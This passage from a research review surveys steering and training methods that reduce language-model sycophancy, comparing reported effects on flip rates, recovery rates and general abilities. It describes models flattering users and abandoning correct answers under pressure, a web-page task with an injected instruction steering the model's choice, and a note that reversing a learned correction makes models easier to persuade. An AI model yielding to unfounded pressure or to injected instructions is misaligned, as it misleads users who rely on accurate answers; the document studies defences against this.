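| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, average at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 points | −1.10 | −5.3 points |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in the logit gap in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Counting answers instead reverses the ranking of the two models, with the roles achieving 103% of CAA's reduction in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. In Gemma, the roles brought agreement close to 50%, the point at which a model sides with the user as often as against them. In Qwen, random vectors produced more than half of CAA's reduction in the logit gap, so much of the effect there may come from general disturbance to the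 model.

The role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. A developer might therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without using a direction for agreement. But it is unclear whether the vectors work because of doubt. Steering Gemma towards a "Contrarian" role reduced sycophancy, and so did steering Qwen away from that role, at the strength chosen by tuning.

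Aamir and Bin Adil cite the paper as showing that such vectors preserve accuracy when the user is correct. The evidence is thin, consisting of eight true and eight false factual claims tested only on Qwen. Qwen responded correctly to all 16 with the Skeptic or Judge vector, but it also did so with CAA and without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three answers were unclear. An earlier keyword count seemed to favour the roles over CAA, but it marked correct answers as evasive, such as the CAA-steered model's agreement that 2 + 2 = 4.

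Eight true claims are too few to rule out the loss of warranted agreement that Buchan found. If steering made a model reject 20% of true claims, a test of eight independent claims would still show no errors about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The paper did not measure general abilities or test whether the steered models would respond to evidence.

### Removing graded features

Bohacek and colleagues used the features from their sycophancy detector, which grow steadily stronger as replies become more sycophantic, to steer Llama-3.1-8B. Their most effective method, clamping, sets the selected features to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged:

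h′ = h − (sum of z f over the selected features)

Here f is a feature's direction and z is its current strength. Like projection removal, clamping leaves the activations unchanged when there is nothing to remove, so in principle it is more selective than adding a fixed vector.

The researchers scored replies to 50 prompts on whether they emotionally validated the user, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's framing. The score is the share of these traits present, so lower is better. Clamping and a system prompt against sycophancy both scored 0.33. A vector representing sycophancy as a personality trait scored 0.43, and features chosen by comparing only two kinds of reply scored 0.45 to 0.47.

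The advantage over other steering methods is modest. The researchers tried ten versions of their method, which scored from 0.33 to 0.48, and the standard error of the best score is about 0.04. They argue that they ran the test more to confirm that the features affect behaviour than to beat prompting.

The score can penalise warranted agreement because it counts accepting the user's framing as sycophantic, even when the framing is sound. In the paper's example of success, a liberal politician asks whether offensive speech is a major problem or not a problem. The steered model chooses neither option and calls for a balance between free speech and safe public spaces. This reply scores as less sycophantic, but it does not show that the model would still agree with a user who was right.

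### Insistence and evidence

Lee tested whether steering can stop a model from abandoning right answers when challenged (flips) while still letting it correct wrong ones (recoveries). The steering vector was the average activation for right answers that the model kept after a challenge, minus the average for those it abandoned. In Qwen3-4B, adding this vector cut the flip rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so overall accuracy did not change. Removing the part that the vector shared with a similar one for wrong answers led to the same trade-off.

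Lee then applied the vector only when a classifier predicted that the model's first answer was right, and in some versions applied the opposite vector otherwise. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. Selective steering therefore seems possible in Qwen3-4B, but classifiers with an AUROC of 0.81 did not predict well enough when the model was right.

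In these experiments, the Qwen models had to answer immediately after the challenge. Lee found that signals for flips and recoveries overlap when replies are short but not when models can finish reasoning, so steering might be more selective with full replies. Lee tested free replies only in OLMo-2 7B, with a 256-token limit, and the vector worked no better there than a random one.

Ma and colleagues came closest to the full test, because they measured responses to both pressure and evidence. They computed one direction from the average shift in activations after an unsupported objection, and another from the average shift after a reference note. Across four models and four sets of questions, the cosine similarity of the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. On TruthfulQA, 26 to 35 of the 50 attention heads that contributed most to the response to pressure were also among the 50 that contributed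 most to the response to evidence.

This suggests that yielding and warranted updating share mechanisms, but the cosine similarities may overstate how much. Both directions come from comparing conversations with a second message to conversations without one, so they share any effect common to all second messages. Using a neutral follow-up in the baseline would control for this. Lee first reported a similarity of 0.785 between comparable directions, but withdrew the result because shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

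To separate the two behaviours, Ma and colleagues removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. They tested steering in 36 settings that differed in the model, the components steered and the aim. They called a setting selective if steering improved updating, both when the note stood alone and when the user presented it as an opinion, without increasing yielding. The number of selective settings rose from 5 with the original directions to 10 after the separation.

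Steering attention heads improved Gemma-3-4B the most, lowering its flip rate by 10.3 percentage points and raising updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting lowered flips by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5 and 1.5. But the test set had only 120 questions, and the lower flip rates work out to Gemma abandoning four fewer of its 39 right answers and Llama five fewer of its 53. Ma and colleagues also picked the best of many settings after seeing the results, and they present the work as preliminary.

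Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted claims from users and from sources described as trustworthy. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, steering and system prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.90. The system prompts mentioned only the user. Half of the claims were correct, so the models lost some useful updates. A method could still reduce deference to users more than deference to good sources, because a high correlation does not mean that the two reductions were equally large.

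### How the methods compare

| Method | Model | Reduction in yielding or sycophancy | Cost to warranted agreement | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, Yang and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale | Unknown | Users who are right, evidence |
| Vector from influential tokens, Nguyen and colleagues | Five models, 8 billion parameters | From 96% to 25% at best | Unknown | Experts who are right |
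| Agreement vector, Buchan | Llama-3-8B | 89% | 14 to 20% less agreement with true statements, or 30% under a neutral prompt | Challenges to an earlier answer, evidence |
| Role vectors, *Playing Devil's Advocate* | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B | 9 to 10 points in Gemma, 4 to 18 in Qwen | No clear errors on eight true claims in Qwen | True claims in Gemma, evidence |
| Clamped features, Bohacek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Score of 0.33, against 0.43 for a trait vector | Unknown | Users who are right, evidence |
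| Vector for keeping right answers, Lee | Qwen3-4B | Flip rate from 6.1% to 0% | Recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5% | Evidence, full replies |
| Separated directions, Ma and colleagues | Four models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Up to 9 points in selective settings | None in 10 of 36 settings | Free-form replies, misleading evidence |

The reductions were measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Steering attention heads, steering with two vectors for facts and opinions, and removing the authority direction also reduced yielding, but none of those experiments tested whether the model still responded to sound evidence. The largest models in the table have 27 and 32 billion parameters, and the only evidence on whether steering reduces their warranted agreement is a test of 16 claims on one of them.

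## Defences that change the weights or the training

Steering works only while extra code is altering the model's activations, and most versions make the same change whatever the input. A change to the weights stays with the model wherever it runs. Training can also teach a model to respond differently to different messages, so the model could in principle learn to resist insistence and still accept evidence.

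Training often changes far more than the behaviour it targets. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained all of Mistral-7B's parameters to make the model withstand unfounded challenges, and its accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, fell from 66% to 8%. A developer can't repair such damage by lowering the strength of the intervention, as they could with steering.

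### A small correction to the decision heads

Sun and colleagues found that persuasive passages work largely by redirecting the attention of one or two decision heads. They therefore froze the rest of the model and trained a correction for these heads alone. A head multiplies each earlier token's activation h by a matrix K to get a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives. The correction adds a term:

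new key = K h + B (A h)

The matrix A reduces h to two numbers, and B turns these two numbers into an adjustment to the key, hence the name "rank-2 correction". In Llama-3-8B, A and B together have only 8,448 entries.

Training rewarded attention to the correct option and penalised attention to the option the passage promoted. It also penalised changes to the model's answers when there was no persuasion. The researchers trained separate corrections for a second task, in which a model picks the best of four web pages for a query and one page contains an added instruction to choose that page.

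| Model | Accuracy under persuasion, before and after | Answers kept without persuasion | Manipulated page chosen, before and after | Page choices kept without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7%, 75.1% | 95.2% | 83.7%, 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.6%, 79.9% | 95.7% | 51.6%, 22.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.8%, 90.1% | 96.4% | 47.1%, 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4%, 75.1% | 95.2% | 51.6%, 19.6% | 79.1% |

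Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points, although the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 to 47 questions. When Sun and colleagues left one kind of appeal (logic, credibility or emotion) out of the training, accuracy under that appeal still rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points. The same training on randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by less than one point.

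The side effects were larger on the web task. Selection of the manipulated page fell by 28.75 to 47.06 points, but the models also changed 18 to 32% of their choices when no page was manipulated. Some of these changes may have been between equally good pages. The training also did not specify a correct page, and the researchers accepted any version that kept at least 75% of ordinary choices on validation data.

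The trivia results cannot show whether a corrected model still accepts a good argument. Each model had answered all its test questions correctly without the passage, and every passage supported a wrong option. A corrected model could therefore score well either by favouring the option it would choose without the passage or by avoiding whatever option the passage supports. The second rule would make it reject good arguments too. Since the same heads carry legitimate evidence on BBQ questions, testing the corrected models on BBQ would help distinguish the two rules, but Sun and colleagues report no such test.

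The researchers have also not yet merged the correction into the model's stored weights. They apply it only when the chosen heads compute attention from the last token. Reversing the correction's sign lowered accuracy under persuasion to between 7% and 37%, so someone able to alter its few thousand numbers could make a model much easier to persuade.

### Adding sycophancy during training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can make a model more sycophantic. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventing this with a persona vector, a direction for a character trait. They used system prompts to elicit replies that showed the trait and replies that did not, then computed the vector as the difference in means between the two sets. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of their work, reports that subtracting the vector at run time reduced the trait but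 also lowered scores on MMLU. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards reduced the trait without lowering those scores.

The idea is the same as for the sycophancy feature that Wang, Zou and Wu added during training. Suppose that imitating the training replies requires a shift of 3 units along the vector. If the researcher supplies 2 units, the parameters need to learn only the remaining 1, and that is all that is left when the researcher removes the vector. In this simplified picture,

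shift learned = shift the data require − shift added

The technique is called preventative steering. The formula also predicts that when the data are harmless and require no shift, the parameters will learn a negative shift to cancel the vector. Chen and Arditi (2025) report a result consistent with this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary medical data while adding the sycophancy vector, its sycophancy score fell from its normal level to about zero, and its MMLU score barely changed.

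This success also calls for caution. If the parameters learn to cancel the vector, the trained model may behave much like one with the vector permanently subtracted. If the vector mixes warranted agreement with sycophancy, subtracting it would suppress both, and neither the sycophancy score nor MMLU would detect the loss of warranted agreement.

The best evidence that preventative steering does less damage than steering at run time concerns hallucination, or making things up. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts, which also made it hallucinate more. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled 93% of the facts. Bringing hallucination back to its original level reduced recall to 37% with run-time steering and to 79% with preventative steering.

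An independent audit found weaker protection against sycophancy. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that induced sycophancy, raising the sycophancy score to at least 89% in each. With the strongest preventative steering, the score was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B.

In the audit, general knowledge stayed almost constant, but refusal behaviour changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, while the score for harmful answers on another benchmark fell from 67% to 61%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so Tang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the change is noise. Neither they nor Chen and Arditi tested whether the trained models still accept good corrections.

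### Training only the components linked to sycophancy

Pinpoint tuning, introduced by Chen, Huang and colleagues, trains the attention heads that most affect sycophancy and freezes the rest of the model. To find these heads, the researchers compared two conversations, one with the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the other with "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" They patched one head at a time from the second conversation into the first and measured how far the model's preference shifted from starting its reply with "Apologies" to starting it with "Yes". About 4% of heads had a notable effect. The researchers trained 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 192 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

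In some of the training conversations, the assistant defended a correct answer after a challenge, and in others it corrected its own wrong answer. The table compares pinpoint tuning with training all parameters on the same data.

| Model | Flip rate, untrained | Flip rate, all parameters | Flip rate, selected heads | Maths score, all parameters | Maths score, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
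| Llama-2-7B | 78.8% | 20.0% | 19.7% | −10.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.1% | 15.9% | 13.3% | −8.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.3% | 13.9% | 8.7% | −4.3 points | +1.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 36.4% | 21.6% | 15.3% | −10.2 points | +1.1 points |

Pinpoint tuning reduced flips at least as much and avoided most of the damage to mathematics. But locating the right heads explains only part of this. In Llama-2-13B, training 64 randomly chosen heads achieved about 81% of the improvement in keeping right answers. LoRA, a common method that trains small low-rank corrections to the weights without first locating sycophancy in the model, reduced the flip rate to 20.3% and preserved general abilities about as well as pinpoint tuning did.

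Chen, Huang and colleagues do not report recovery rates, but their other figures imply them:

recovery rate = (accuracy after − accuracy before × share of right answers kept) / (1 − accuracy before)

Before pinpoint tuning, Llama-2-13B corrected about 41% of its wrong answers when challenged ((0.303 − 0.490 × 0.189) / 0.510). After tuning, it corrected about 13% ((0.476 − 0.470 × 0.867) / 0.530). The tuned model abandoned right answers at about the same rate, and its overall accuracy barely changed after a challenge. Despite the examples of self-correction, the model seems to have learned mainly to change its answers less often.

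The lower recovery rate does not necessarily mean that the tuned model is worse at changing its answer when it has good reason to. The untuned model apologised after almost every challenge, so many of its corrections came from giving in, and the user never supplied any evidence. A test in which users give informative corrections is still missing. The improvement barely carried over to opinions. On three sets of questions where users stated their views, the tuned model agreed with them 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before tuning.

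A later method trains individual MLP neurons instead of attention heads. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders and probes to select about 3% of the neurons in Gemma-2 models, then trained only those. They also tried pinpoint tuning on Gemma-2-2B, where it had almost no effect on agreement with users' opinions.

Their own method gave mixed results in that model. Preference for the user's view fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The falls are ambiguous, because a model choosing between the two answers at random would also score 50%. The training examples taught the model to resist users' false beliefs, and none of the benchmarks that O'Brien and colleagues used measures whether it accepts true ones.

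### Training a model to ignore the pressure

Consistency training teaches a model to respond as if the pressure were absent. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two versions. One trains the model to give the same reply it gave to a neutral prompt when a user's opinion is added to that prompt. The other trains the model's residual-stream activations on the prompt with the opinion to match those on the neutral prompt. Both reduce sycophancy by similar amounts.

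*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that training on replies protected models more strongly against jailbreaks than matching activations did, but matching activations had virtually no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

Training a model to answer consistently is right only if the words added to the prompt are irrelevant. When the model's answer to the neutral prompt is wrong and the user suggests the right one, this training rewards the model for repeating its mistake. The training would need separate examples in which the user's message should change the answer.

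### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Training can include both cases from the start, without first identifying any internal representation. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B debate trivia questions. At each turn they generated several possible replies, so each debate branched into a tree. They scored each reply by whether it was right and what it led to:

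score = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies that follow it

When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the preferred example. The researchers balanced the data between cases of resisting a wrong answer and cases of accepting a right one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other:

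loss = −log σ(β (change in log-probability of preferred reply − change in log-probability of other reply))

The changes are relative to the model before this stage of training, and β is a constant. For comparison, the researchers trained other models only on the examples of resistance.

| Model | Training | Right answers kept under bad persuasion | Right answers adopted under good persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
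| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

If the test had included only bad persuasion, resistance training could have looked successful in the two smaller models. The balanced training also helped when the model was only asked whether it was sure. That question lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1% without the balanced training, but accuracy stayed at about 73% with it.

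Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied how a trained model decides whether to change its answer by predicting its changes from six measurements. Only two were significant predictors, the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B itself gave to its original answer and to the proposed one, and these alone predicted 96% of its decisions. The model thus switches when it already gives the alternative a higher probability. This is sensible for trivia it has partly learned, but it could lead the model to reject a sound correction to which it gives a low probability or accept a plausible falsehood.

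### Where knowledge runs out

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested this kind of training on harder material. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Over three turns, a user argued for the right answer if the model had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right. They then trained versions of the model with DPO.

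| Version | Flip rate, knowledge | Recovery rate, knowledge | Flip rate, safety | Recovery rate, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Prompt urging caution | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Trained on resistance only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Trained on both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. One likely reason is that it had initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly. Training cannot easily teach a model which claims to accept if it can't tell true ones from false ones and both are worded as "The correct answer is actually" followed by an appeal.

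Including the source's reliability in the training data could help in such cases. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare assertions and accept testimony, using labels that ignored whether the testimony was reliable. As they gave more weight to acceptance, the rate at which the model followed a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, while the rate at which it rejected a source no more accurate than chance fell from 85% to 0%. Before training, these rates were 67% and 52%, so the training weakened the model's ability to tell the two sources apart.

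They then built artificial questions with two possible answers. Clues of known reliability give the model's answer a probability p of being right, and a source that is right with probability r asserts the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the model's answer become

p (1 − r) : (1 − p) r

The source's answer is more likely to be correct exactly when the source's reliability, r, is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer, p. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore overturn an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%.

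Training with DPO on these examples raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 60% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen only to imitate the correct replies gave 50%, so the comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter. It also took a more reliable source to change the trained models' answers when they had stronger grounds for them. In a separate test where a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50% disagreed with Qwen, training raised the share of answers it kept from 44% to 85%.

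But the model learned to trust what a source says about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's figure, the trained Qwen model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% before training. A manipulative user could exploit this by claiming to be right 95% of the time, much as Kumar and Chopra's notes were presented as coming from a verified source. Yang and Yeung suggest also training on cases where an audit contradicts the source's figure.

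### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Reduction in yielding | Acceptance of good corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 correction | Accuracy under persuasion up by 12 to 41 points | Not tested |
| Preventative steering | Sycophancy score of 28 to 76% after training on sycophantic data, against at least 89% without it | Not tested |
| Pinpoint tuning, Llama-2-13B | Flip rate from 81% to 13% | Recovery rate after bare doubt from about 41% to 13%, informative corrections not tested |
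| Training on both kinds of persuasion, Llama-3.1-8B | Flip rate from 97% to 74% on knowledge and from 94% to 14% on safety | Recovery rate from 99% to 89% on knowledge and from 72% to 70% on safety |

Training on both kinds of persuasion is the only approach with direct evidence of selectivity, and the only one that doesn't use interpretability. Its advantage comes from the examples and their labels, which show when the model should change its answer. The other approaches could use such examples too. For instance, a researcher could train the rank-2 correction on passages that argue for right answers and passages that argue for wrong ones, then test whether so small a change can learn to distinguish the two.

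It is also unknown what balanced training changes inside a model. Stengel-Eskin, Tan, Yang and their colleagues measured answers and probabilities but not activations. The training might have separated the model's responses to pressure and to evidence, or only changed how much more plausible an alternative must seem before the model accepts it. Repeating the head-by-head tests on a model before and after balanced training would help show which.
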